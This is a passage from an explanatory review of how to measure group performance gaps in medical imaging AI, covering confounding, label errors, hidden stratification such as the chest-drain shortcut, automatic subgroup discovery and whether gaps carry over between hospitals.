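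The results for false positives are clearer. The median racial gap in false positive rate was 0.210 in the pooled data, compared with 0.118 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.059 in CheXpert, while the gap expected by chance barely changed. Differences between the hospitals probably explain much of the pooled gap, but not all of it.

Insurance is an example of confounding by age. Medicare is US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, and patients aged 60 or over provided 81% of the X-rays in that group, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Within age bands, no insurance gap in AUROC was significant, but a gap typically had to exceed 0.107 to reach significance. The FPR results again provide better evidence. Within hospitals, the median insurance gap in FPR was 0.089, far above the 0.020 expected by chance. Within age bands, it was 0.063, compared with 0.054 expected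 by chance.

The age gaps persisted within hospitals, in AUROC for 64 models and in FPR for 116. So age, unlike race, clearly affected how well many of the models ranked patients. The study doesn't establish whether older and younger patients' images differ in difficulty or whether a better model could rank both groups equally well.

### When one group's labels are wrong more often

Errors in recorded diagnoses can damage a model during training, distort its threshold and corrupt the test meant to reveal the damage. Stanley and colleagues studied the first two problems by adding label errors to a set of about 192,000 mammograms. Radiologists grade breast density from A (least dense) to D (most dense), and the model had to separate A and B from C and D. The researchers relabelled the images of 30% of grade C patients as less dense, in one group at a time.

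They set each model's threshold to give an overall FPR of 10% on a separate set of images, first with correct labels and then with the same kind of errors. They always measured the final results against the original labels, which they assumed were correct. The table shows sensitivity in the group with the wrong labels:

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | No errors | Errors in training only | Errors in training and threshold setting |
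|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third of images | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

The effect depended on the group's size and its separability (how easily a model can tell an image's group from the image itself). A network could identify the three manufacturers perfectly. When the labels for a small manufacturer group were wrong, sensitivity fell sharply for that group and hardly changed for the others, apparently because the model learned the errors as a rule for that manufacturer alone.

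When Hologic's labels were wrong, the model gave dense tissue lower scores in all three groups, but setting the threshold with correct labels largely compensated for this. Setting it with the wrong labels made the results much worse. Dense images relabelled as less dense made up about 21% of the Hologic images recorded as less dense, so even a perfect model would have had an apparent FPR of about 21%. Lowering the apparent FPR to 10% required a much higher threshold, and the model then missed almost half of the dense Hologic images.

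The random third shows that label errors in one group don't always create a gap. The model couldn't distinguish these patients from the others, so the errors lowered sensitivity to about 0.83 in all three thirds. A tester who only compared the groups would have missed this drop.

Finding such errors usually requires a set of correct labels, which few developers have. For models that outline structures in images, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) propose a partial substitute in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They look for places where a model's high-confidence predictions differ from the annotator's labels, and check whether these are more common in one group. This can flag suspicious labels, but a model trained on biased labels may also make wrong predictions with high confidence. Their method for reducing the resulting disparities works only if the developer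 correctly identifies which group has the cleaner labels.

### Can biased data show that a model is biased?

Label errors were central to the dispute over whether chest X-ray models underdiagnose some groups. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each dataset at random into training and test images, any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. Such a test can find bias in a fair model or miss it in a biased one.

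For example, suppose two groups each have 200 sick and 800 healthy patients. Group A's labels are correct, but doctors missed 50 of the sick patients in group B and recorded them as healthy. Both models in the table have a sensitivity of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in group A. One works equally well in group B, while the other has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes:

| Result in group B | Fair model | Model that repeats the mistakes |
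|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 160 of 200 (0.80) | 120 of 200 (0.60) |
| Measured sensitivity | 120 of 150 (0.80) | 120 of 150 (0.80) |
| True FPR | 80 of 800 (0.10) | 80 of 800 (0.10) |
| Measured FPR | 120 of 850 (0.14) | 80 of 850 (0.09) |

The fair model appears to raise too many false alarms in group B because it correctly flags 40 people whom doctors missed. The other model misses twice as many sick patients in group B as in group A, yet it passes the test almost perfectly. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows mathematically that if labels are wrong more often in one group, a classifier that looks fair on those labels will have unequal true error rates. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) found experimentally that changing labels in either the training or test data altered the measured gaps.

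Bernhardt and colleagues argued that if the test labels are accurate enough to reveal underdiagnosis, the training labels must be accurate too, so the model can't have learned to underdiagnose from them, and that if the labels are biased, the test can't be trusted. The labels were imperfect. When other researchers compared some of CheXpert's software-extracted labels with radiologists' annotations, the F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76.

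The dilemma is a strong objection to the claim that the models learned underdiagnosis from doctors' mistakes, but a weaker one to the claim that they miss more disease in some groups, because that can happen even with perfect labels. For instance, a group may have too few training images, or a shared threshold may work poorly for it. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) argues more broadly that testers must rule out confounders before attributing a gap to group membership.

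According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conceded in their reply that base rates differed, that training on biased data is difficult and that software-extracted labels have limitations. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such models in clinics.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of a gap may not matter clinically, since a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy may go untreated either way. But the cause does affect which remedy will work, because reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds won't correct wrong labels.

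### Matching, stratifying and resampling

Matching is one way to compare groups as if their patients were more alike. It pairs patients in one group with similar patients in another, such as those of the same age at the same hospital, and leaves out anyone without a match. The result applies only to the kinds of patients found in both groups. If the oldest patients in one group have no match, the comparison excludes their results.

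Stratifying divides patients by the confounder and compares groups within each division, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with hospitals and age bands. It keeps more patients but can leave very few in each division. When Lotfinia's team divided patients by hospital, age and view together, a racial gap in AUROC typically had to exceed 0.143 to be significant. Averaging the gaps across divisions can also mislead, because the worst-served group may be different in each one.

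Resampling builds a new test set by drawing patients from the old one until the groups have a similar mix. Glocker and colleagues did this for race, age and base rate. The table shows the share of images with disease that the models missed:

| Label and dataset | Test set | White: missed | Asian: missed | Black: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
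| | Resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Effusion, CheXpert | Original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| | Resampled | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| | Resampled | 15% | 18% | 20% |

Resampling removed the gap for "no finding" in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR, which suggests that differences in age and base rates were largely responsible. The gaps for effusion hardly changed. In CheXpert, Black patients had a slightly lower AUROC for effusion than other groups, and Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models really were worse at detecting it in Black patients.

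They also tested the models on images from the other hospital. For the "no finding" label, a model trained on CheXpert missed disease in 25% of Black patients' images in MIMIC-CXR, the same rate as a model trained on MIMIC-CXR. This is further evidence that the test patients mattered more than what each model had learned. It isn't conclusive, because more than three-quarters of the images in both training sets came from White patients, so the models could share a weakness.

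Resampling repeats existing patients, so it adds no information about a small group. It can't correct wrong labels either. All three methods also work only if the tester has recorded the confounders that matter. Few datasets record how advanced each patient's disease was, for example, so a gap that remains after adjusting for age and hospital could still come from differences in severity.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) sets out when an adjustment can fully explain a gap. Among patients with the same value of the confounder, the model's scores and the true outcomes must follow the same pattern in every group. Adjusting for base rate works if the disease looks the same in every group and the model doesn't use group membership. If women and men with the same disease have different symptoms,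 equalising the base rates won't remove the gap.

They tested their method on US census data, using models that predicted income and public health insurance coverage. Adjusting for the models' inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with otherwise similar records had different outcomes depending on their group.

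### What adjustment can hide

An adjusted gap can be zero while patients in one group still get worse results. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.90 in patients under 60 and 0.70 in older patients. Half of all patients with the disease are 60 or over, but in group D 80% are. Sensitivity is 0.80 overall and 0.74 in group D. Pfohl and colleagues' method reweights the whole population to have the same ages as group D, which lowers overall sensitivity to 0.74. Age therefore accounts for the entire gap, but the model still misses 26% of group D's sick patients, compared with 20% overall.

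The same objection applies to comparing patients within each hospital. If Black patients mostly attend a hospital with old scanners, this comparison leaves out a disadvantage they experience. Adjusting for X-ray view may also partly adjust for severity, and one group may be sicker because its members had to wait longer for care.

The model may still be at fault even when the adjusted gap is zero. In the example, sensitivity might be low in older patients because the developer trained the model on too few of them. Pfohl and colleagues show that even a very poor model can pass this kind of test, so adjustment can't distinguish cases that are inherently hard from cases the model handles badly. The problem is worst when the groups barely overlap. For example, if an image's other features are enough to identify the scanner that took it, adjusting for all of them will seem to explain any gap between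 scanners.

On the other hand, an unadjusted gap doesn't tell a developer what to fix. In the two-hospital example, it would suggest a problem with how the model handles group B, when the real problem is at hospital 2. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting adjusted results alongside unadjusted ones, and choosing what to adjust for from knowledge of how the differences arose. Each analysis answers a different question:

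| Analysis | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted gap across all the patients a model will serve | Which groups does the model fail most often? |
| Gap within one hospital | Would patients at this hospital get unequal results? |
| Gap among patients of the same age, with the same X-ray view | Does the model work less well for one group even when these characteristics are the same? |
| Gap measured against experts' new labels | Does the gap remain when the recorded diagnoses are more accurate? |

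A health service deciding whether a model would widen inequalities needs the unadjusted gap, even if differences in age or hospital explain all of it. A developer deciding whether to collect new training data, change the threshold or improve the labels also needs the adjusted gaps.

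## How can a badly served group be found when no one has labelled it?

Comparing groups requires a record of who belongs to each, and many groups that matter to doctors have none. A single diagnostic label can cover several kinds of patient, and a model can fail on one kind while its average performance stays high. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, lists it among the field's recurring failures.

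The main example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A model can therefore score well by detecting drains, even though patients with drains are already being treated and those without a drain most need an alert.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a widely copied model on the ChestX-ray14 dataset:

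| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The difference in precision is weaker evidence than the difference in AUROC, because pneumothorax is more common in patients with drains. It is also unclear how many of the pneumothorax cases had drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the share at 80%. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used other annotations of the same dataset and found drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women with pneumothorax.

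### Three ways to look for hidden groups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three methods. The first, schema completion, means listing the important subtypes in advance and labelling them in the test set. They applied it to a model that detects hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance:

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
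| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |

The model missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical. The estimate for subtle fractures is based on about four misses, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.76 to 0.96. Still, subtle fractures are the ones for which a doctor would most want a second opinion.

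The researchers also tested a model that separates normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for patients with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The dataset's original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures, so the model had probably learned to overlook degenerative disease. The researchers doubted that this would harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

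Labelling subtypes in advance also lets a tester adjust for confounders. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* did this for mammograms. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, made a missed abnormality more likely even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. But labelling takes a lot of expert time and can't reveal a subtype that no one thought to list.

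The second method is error auditing, in which an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist discovered the pneumothorax problem this way, by noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled drains throughout the test set. That step is essential because a feature that is common among the errors may be just as common among all cases. If women make up 60% of missed cases and 60% of all cases, the model misses women no more often than men. Auditing also depends on what the expert happens to notice, and a rare subtype may appear among the errors only once or twice.

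The third method is to use an algorithm to sort the cases into clusters, then check whether the model does worse in some of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a simple algorithm that places each case in the cluster whose average it most resembles. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed on the bone X-rays, where the high-error and low-error clusters had similar proportions of cases with implants (29% and 26%) and degenerative disease (12% and 8%).

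### A pneumothorax model that passed

A later study suggests that a model can avoid the drain problem. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (*BMJ Open*, 2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program that looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays. Three specialist radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations, distinguishing simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side.

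| Patients | Simple cases | AUROC, simple | Tension cases | AUROC, tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

Seah and colleagues treated a fall in AUROC of more than 0.05 as clinically significant and ruled out a fall that large in every group. The margin is lenient for such an accurate model. At an AUROC of 0.981, the model ranks 1.9% of pairs wrongly, and a fall of 0.05 would raise that to 6.9%. But the lenient margin did not affect the result, because the largest fall was only 0.013, for simple pneumothorax in patients who were not upright.

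The result for patients without drains is strong evidence that the program can recognise a pneumothorax without a drain in the image. One likely reason is that its developers trained it to detect drains, fractures and air under the skin as separate findings. Of the four features, only the patient's position had no training label, and performance fell most for patients who weren't upright. Seah and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, since a pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient is lying down.

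The developer, Annalise.ai, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors, not including Oakden-Rayner, were its employees or on secondment to it. The test images came from the same population as the training images, so an independent test elsewhere would be more convincing. For each group, the study reports only AUROC. At a single threshold, the program could still miss more cases in patients without drains if it gave them lower scores overall. The study tested only groups that the researchers already knew to check.

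### How automatic discovery works

Automatic methods search for groups that no one has listed. Most of them have the same basic steps:

1. Turn each case into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. For an image, this often comes from the last layer of the model under test, just before it calculates a score. It can also come from a separate model.
2. Group cases with similar vectors. Some methods also take the model's errors into account.
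3. Rank the groups by performance and describe what the cases in the worst ones have in common.
4. Check on new patients that the model does badly in the group described.

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) explain why the first two steps can work. A model calculates its score from the vector in its last layer, so if two groups' vectors are distributed the same way, their scores must be too. If the model makes more errors in one of two groups with the same diagnosis, their vectors must therefore be distributed differently, and the larger the gap in error rates, the larger that difference must be. The groups may still overlap too much for an algorithm to separate them cleanly.

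Their method, GEORGE, clusters the vectors separately within each diagnosis. They tried it on photographs of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant. It separated benign lesions photographed with a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify, from those without one. In 70% of runs it also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The model's AUROC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for distinguishing cancers from benign lesions without a patch, and 0.875 for distinguishing cancers from benign lesions that had needed a biopsy.

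GEORGE then retrains the model to do as well as possible in the cluster where it performs worst. This didn't help with the skin lesions. After retraining, AUROC was 0.876 for the biopsied group, and overall AUROC fell to 0.927. Retraining with the correct group labels did no better, probably because these lesions are hard to classify. Doctors had also been unable to diagnose them by eye.

Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, designed, groups cases by both similarity and error. For each case and each possible group, it multiplies three things:

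size of the group × fit of the vector × (fit of the true label × fit of the model's prediction)^γ

The tester chooses γ, which sets how much errors count. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a missed cancer's vector has a fit of 0.3 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2. Missed cancers are rare in group 1 and common in group 2, so the part in brackets is 0.1 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2. If γ is 0, errors don't count, and the case has a 60% chance of belonging to group 1. If γ is 1, the products are 0.03 and 0.12, so the case has an 80% chance of belonging to group 2. Domino takes its vectors from a model trained on images paired with text, so it can search thousands of phrases for the one that best describes each group.

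AFISP works with patient records instead of images. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) tested it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They used data from 60,998 hospital stays, with 91 characteristics such as age, other illnesses and how the patient was admitted. AFISP first finds the fraction of patients for whom the model is expected to perform worst, given those characteristics. The model's expected performance on these patients is a lower limit for any group of the same size defined by those characteristics. AFISP then looks for simple rules that pick out the patients in that fraction.

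The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall. The team looked for groups in which it fell below 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model, and found 13. The model did worst for patients with both anaemia and a non-specific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 groups combined two characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would have missed them.

Some of this drop may be unavoidable, because patients with sepsis or respiratory failure are all seriously ill and so harder to rank by risk. But adding training data from the worst group raised that group's AUROC, so part of the gap was avoidable.

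| Method | Source of the vectors or features | How it groups cases | How it describes a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The model under test | Similarity, within each diagnosis | A person looks at the images |
| Domino | A separate model of images and text | Similarity, true label and prediction | A matching phrase |
| AFISP | Patient records | Rules that pick out the worst-served fraction | The rule itself |

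### How often does the search succeed?

Real datasets rarely come with a list of the groups in which a model fails, so researchers usually create failures and see whether a method finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran 1,235 such tests on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each test, they made a group rare in the training data, mislabelled some of it, or linked the label to an irrelevant feature. Their method, Domino, identified the group in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

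Higher success rates usually come from easier tests. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), a method called PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted groups, and only 2% of the groups it reported were false. But the test used artificial images and a model that was almost always wrong on the planted groups while being right about 99% of the time on other images, and few medical models fail a group so completely.

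Success also depends on which vectors represent the cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured precision at ten, the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered group that belong to the group the researchers had planted. With simulated predictions on chest X-rays, it was 0.765 for vectors from a model trained on X-rays and their reports, and 0.695 for the best vectors from images alone. For brain recordings, the corresponding figures were 0.697 and 0.532. Vectors from the model under test did worst for rare or mislabelled groups. They were competitive when the model relied on an irrelevant feature, as one would expect, since a model that relies on chest drains, for example, must represent them somehow.

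Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, extended Domino to use radiology reports and metadata, such as the X-ray view. They trained models to fail in three ways and measured precision at ten over 100 runs of each:

| Source of the vectors | Model relies on medical devices | Side views rare in training | Frontal views mislabelled |
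|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| No grouping (all errors) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

No source was best for all three failures. Metadata was best at finding the side views, but only because it records the view, so that group was not really hidden. For mislabelled images, clustering the images was no better than looking at all the errors together. More than half of the runs that used metadata alone found no valid group, partly because each test set had only 300 images, 60 of them from the failing group.

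These scores also overstate what a hospital could expect. Each of Liu and colleagues' runs produced five groups, and they reported the score of the one that best matched the planted group. A hospital couldn't make that choice because it wouldn't know the right group in advance. If a fifth of the images belong to the planted group, the best of five random sets of ten images has a precision of 0.35 on average, compared with 0.20 for a single random set.

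### Why a search always finds a bad group

A search for the worst results also finds those that are due to chance. In the earlier example, eight groups each had a true sensitivity of 0.80 and 50 patients with the disease, and the worst measured result was about 0.72. With 1,000 such groups, it would be about 0.60, which would look like a serious failure.

Subbaswamy and colleagues compared AFISP with Slice Finder, which tests every combination of up to two characteristics. Slice Finder flagged 748 of 34,716 possible groups, including all 13 that AFISP found. Testing that many groups at the usual 5% level would flag about 1,700 by chance, so a search like this needs a strict correction for multiple testing.

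AFISP uses Holm's correction and ignores small differences, but its reported p-values still seem too low. The AUROC for patients with lung disease and no infection had a 95% interval of 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the cut-off of 0.944, yet the corrected p-value was below 0.0001. The test apparently treated 100 resamples of the same patients as separate observations. The team also found and tested the groups in the same patients, all from one hospital network. The worst groups have AUROCs so far below the cut-off that they are probably real, but those close to it need checking.

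Grouping cases by the model's predictions can also produce a large accuracy gap that does not show which kinds of patient the model serves badly. The model in an earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 at a base rate of 5%, which made it 90% accurate. If an algorithm puts the patients with positive results in one group and those with negative results in another, accuracy is 30% in the first and 99% in the second, a gap of 69 percentage points.

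In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a version of Domino that groups cases by their vectors and the model's predictions, without the true labels. On skin lesions, it found a group of 738 images in which the model was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. The group may consist mainly of lesions that the model called malignant, and when cancer is rare, most positive results are wrong even if the model is good.

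They also found groups of chest X-rays in which a model for detecting enlarged hearts was less than 60% accurate, compared with about 90% in most groups. Dividing patients by recorded attributes did not reveal any group with accuracy that low. The same objection applies, though less strongly, because the method also found groups that the researchers had planted by adding artificial marks to the X-rays.

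### Clusters that match nothing a doctor would recognise

A cluster is most useful if someone can say what its members have in common. The chest X-ray groups that Bissoto and colleagues found did not match patients' age, sex or ethnicity. The skin groups matched lesion size and colour, but dividing lesions by those features did not reproduce the large gaps. *LADDER* (2024), which introduces a method that uses language to find and describe groups, reports that Domino's groups are often incoherent. The new method's precision at ten on medical images was 50% better than that of earlier methods.

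Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, compared clusters with labelled groups on three kinds of image. Their method, CAPRA, starts from attributes that a doctor would recognise, such as age band or image quality. It estimates each one from the image and corrects the estimates using a small set of patients for whom the attribute is known. On the eye photographs, most of the benefit came from labelling only 2% to 5% of the data. The table shows the performance gap between groups, in percentage points:

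| Images | Labelled groups | Clusters of similar images | CAPRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 4.9 | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Skin lesions | 33.4 | 51.0 | 10.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 6.3 | 81.3 | 22.5 |

Li and colleagues count a smaller measured gap as better, but an audit needs an accurate estimate. CAPRA was more accurate than clustering for the eye photographs and chest X-rays, though it still overstated both gaps. For skin lesions, it missed two-thirds of the gap, and simple clustering came closer. The large gaps between clusters could be real if they reflect a problem that the labels don't record. But on eye and skin images, the clusters agreed with the most important labelled attribute for less than 40% of cases, so a tester would have little idea what to check.

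### Confirming a suspected group

Clusters can suggest explanations that researchers can test. Olesen and colleagues investigated why chest X-ray models detect some diseases better in one sex than in the other. The clusters with the best and worst results for pneumothorax had very different shares of X-rays with chest drains, which suggested that the model was relying on drains.

The researchers then checked this explanation against separate drain labels. In the CheXpert dataset, about half of both men and women with pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men had a drain but only 14.7% of women, so a model that treats a drain as a sign of disease would raise more false alarms in men. AUROC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set (p > 0.1). This supports the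 explanation, but only 972 images had drain labels, so the second result doesn't prove that the gap disappeared.

The same method led to a new hypothesis that the model treats ECG wires as a sign of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. In patients with the disease, wires were visible in 99% of the images sampled from the best cluster and 50% of those from the worst. In patients without it, the figures were 10% and 95%. The hypothesis remains unconfirmed because the researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled the wires themselves and did not repeat the balancing test.

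To confirm a group, a tester should write down a description of it, such as "pneumothorax without a drain", and have experts apply it to new patients without seeing the model's results. Rerunning the clustering algorithm on new data is not enough if it uses the model's errors or predictions, because grouping patients that way can itself produce a low-scoring group.

A confirmation test needs far fewer patients than the search, because it checks only one group. If sensitivity is 0.80 in other patients and really is 0.60 in the suspected group, 50 new patients with the disease from that group are enough to detect the difference about 90% of the time. If the original result was due to chance, the new estimate will usually be close to 0.80.

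Failing to find a badly served group is much weaker evidence than finding one. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that AFISP can't detect poor performance in patients with HIV if the test data include few or none of them. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and recommend using them alongside ordinary tests on accurately labelled, representative data.

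## Does a gap measured at one hospital hold at another?

Developers usually measure a model's group gap on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data (its home hospitals). At a new hospital, the same model's gap can widen, shrink or change direction because the patients, equipment or labels are different.

A difference in patients alone can change the gap between groups from one hospital to another. Suppose a model detects 90% of large effusions and 60% of small ones in both groups. At the home hospital, half of the effusions in each group are large, so sensitivity is 75% for both. At a new hospital, 80% of group A's effusions are large but only 20% of group B's are, so sensitivity is 84% for group A and 66% for group B.

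A correction that closes a gap at one hospital can create one at another that uses different equipment. In the earlier bell-curve example, X-ray equipment raised group B's scores by 0.5. Suppose a developer trains the model to subtract 0.5 from the scores of images that look like group B's, so that with a shared threshold of 0.75, sensitivity is 0.77 in both groups. If a new hospital uses the same equipment for everyone, group B's scores are no longer raised, but the model still subtracts 0.5 from them, and group B's sensitivity falls to 0.60. Without the correction, the model would have had no gap there.

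Differences in labelling can change the measured gap without changing anyone's care. As in the earlier example, a fair model seems to raise too many false alarms in a group whose illnesses doctors have missed. If doctors miss those illnesses at only one of two hospitals, the model will look unfair only there.

A model can also learn local habits. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tested whether patterns in how staff monitor patients help to predict deaths in intensive care. They helped at the hospital where the model was trained. Across a large group of other hospitals they had no clear benefit, improving predictions at only 48% of them. When the model was trained on many hospitals instead, the patterns also helped at hospitals it had not seen. The study measured overall performance, but a gap between groups that depends on local habits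 could also change from one hospital to another.

Gaps can differ between hospitals even when both supplied training data. Lotfinia and colleagues trained their models on images from both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, but the median racial gap in false positive rate was twice as large in MIMIC-CXR.

Researchers seldom test models at outside centres, and they compare groups even less often. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. Only 27 tested a model at an outside centre, and 11 compared groups of mothers.

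### How well fairness at home predicts fairness elsewhere

The main study of this question, separate from the CheXzero study, is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They used six chest X-ray datasets:

| Dataset | Location | Images | Labelled "no finding" | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 40% | Yes |
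| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10% | Yes |
| ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda | 112,120 | 54% | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | Not available | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 35% | No |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41% | No |

They trained most of their models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on the other five. Each model looked for one of four labels: "no finding", effusion, pneumothorax or an enlarged heart. The researchers used six training methods:

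| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises average error |
| ReSample | Shows the model images from small groups more often |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the group with the largest error |
| DANN | Penalises the model if a second network can identify a patient's group from its internal features |
| CDANN | Does the same separately for patients with and without the condition |
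| Moving average | Averages the model's settings over the course of training |

With four labels, four patient attributes, six methods, 12 settings for each method and three repeats, there were 3,456 models.

The researchers measured the gap in FPR for "no finding". For the other labels, they used the false negative rate (FNR), the share of patients with the condition whom the model misses. Each gap was the difference in rates between one of four pairs of groups: patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, Black and White patients, women and men, or Black women and White men.

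At the hospital where they were trained, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the false negative rate differed by about 20 percentage points between age groups, and the training methods GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. But for "no finding", models with smaller error-rate gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, as expected given the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. They also had lower precision.

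The researchers then checked whether the models with the smallest gaps at home also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. Models that ranked patients better at home, as measured by AUROC, also did so on new data, but the size of the gap was much less predictable. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation between the gap at home and the gap elsewhere, and three had a positive correlation below 0.5. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax when comparing Black women with White men.

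The second figure is less certain than it looks. Of the new datasets, only CheXpert records race. If the researchers used only the 15% of CheXpert set aside for testing, about 75 images would have come from Black women with pneumothorax, assuming they had the condition at the average rate. The published p-value of 0.004 is calculated across models, so it doesn't account for the small number of patients. Still, a model's fairness where it was trained failed to predict its fairness elsewhere in too many combinations for a developer to rely on it.

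### How a gap changes between hospitals

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into parts:

new gap = old gap + change in one group's error rate − change in the other's

For example, a "no finding" model trained on CheXpert had almost no FPR gap between women and men on CheXpert data (−0.1 percentage points). On MIMIC-CXR, its FPR rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The formula gives a new gap of 3.0 points, close to the reported 3.2. The model did worse for both sexes, but it now misclassified sick women as healthy more often than it did sick men.

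The formula is just arithmetic, so it doesn't explain why women's results changed more. But it shows that a model with no gap at the hospital where it was developed can develop one when it is moved to another. A gap can also shrink because the better-served group's results fell more than the other group's, which is unintended levelling down.

### Which selection rule worked best?

A developer often has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospital that will use it. The 2024 study compared eight rules for making this choice. It first excluded models whose home AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. Each rule then picked one of the remaining models using home data alone, and the study compared that model's gap on new data with the smallest gap any of the models had there. It repeated this for 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, 16 of them from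 CheXpert.

On average, the gap elsewhere was smaller when the researchers chose the model whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's group than when they chose the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. To measure how much information the features contained, they froze each model and trained a simple classifier to predict age, race or sex from them. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap on new data.

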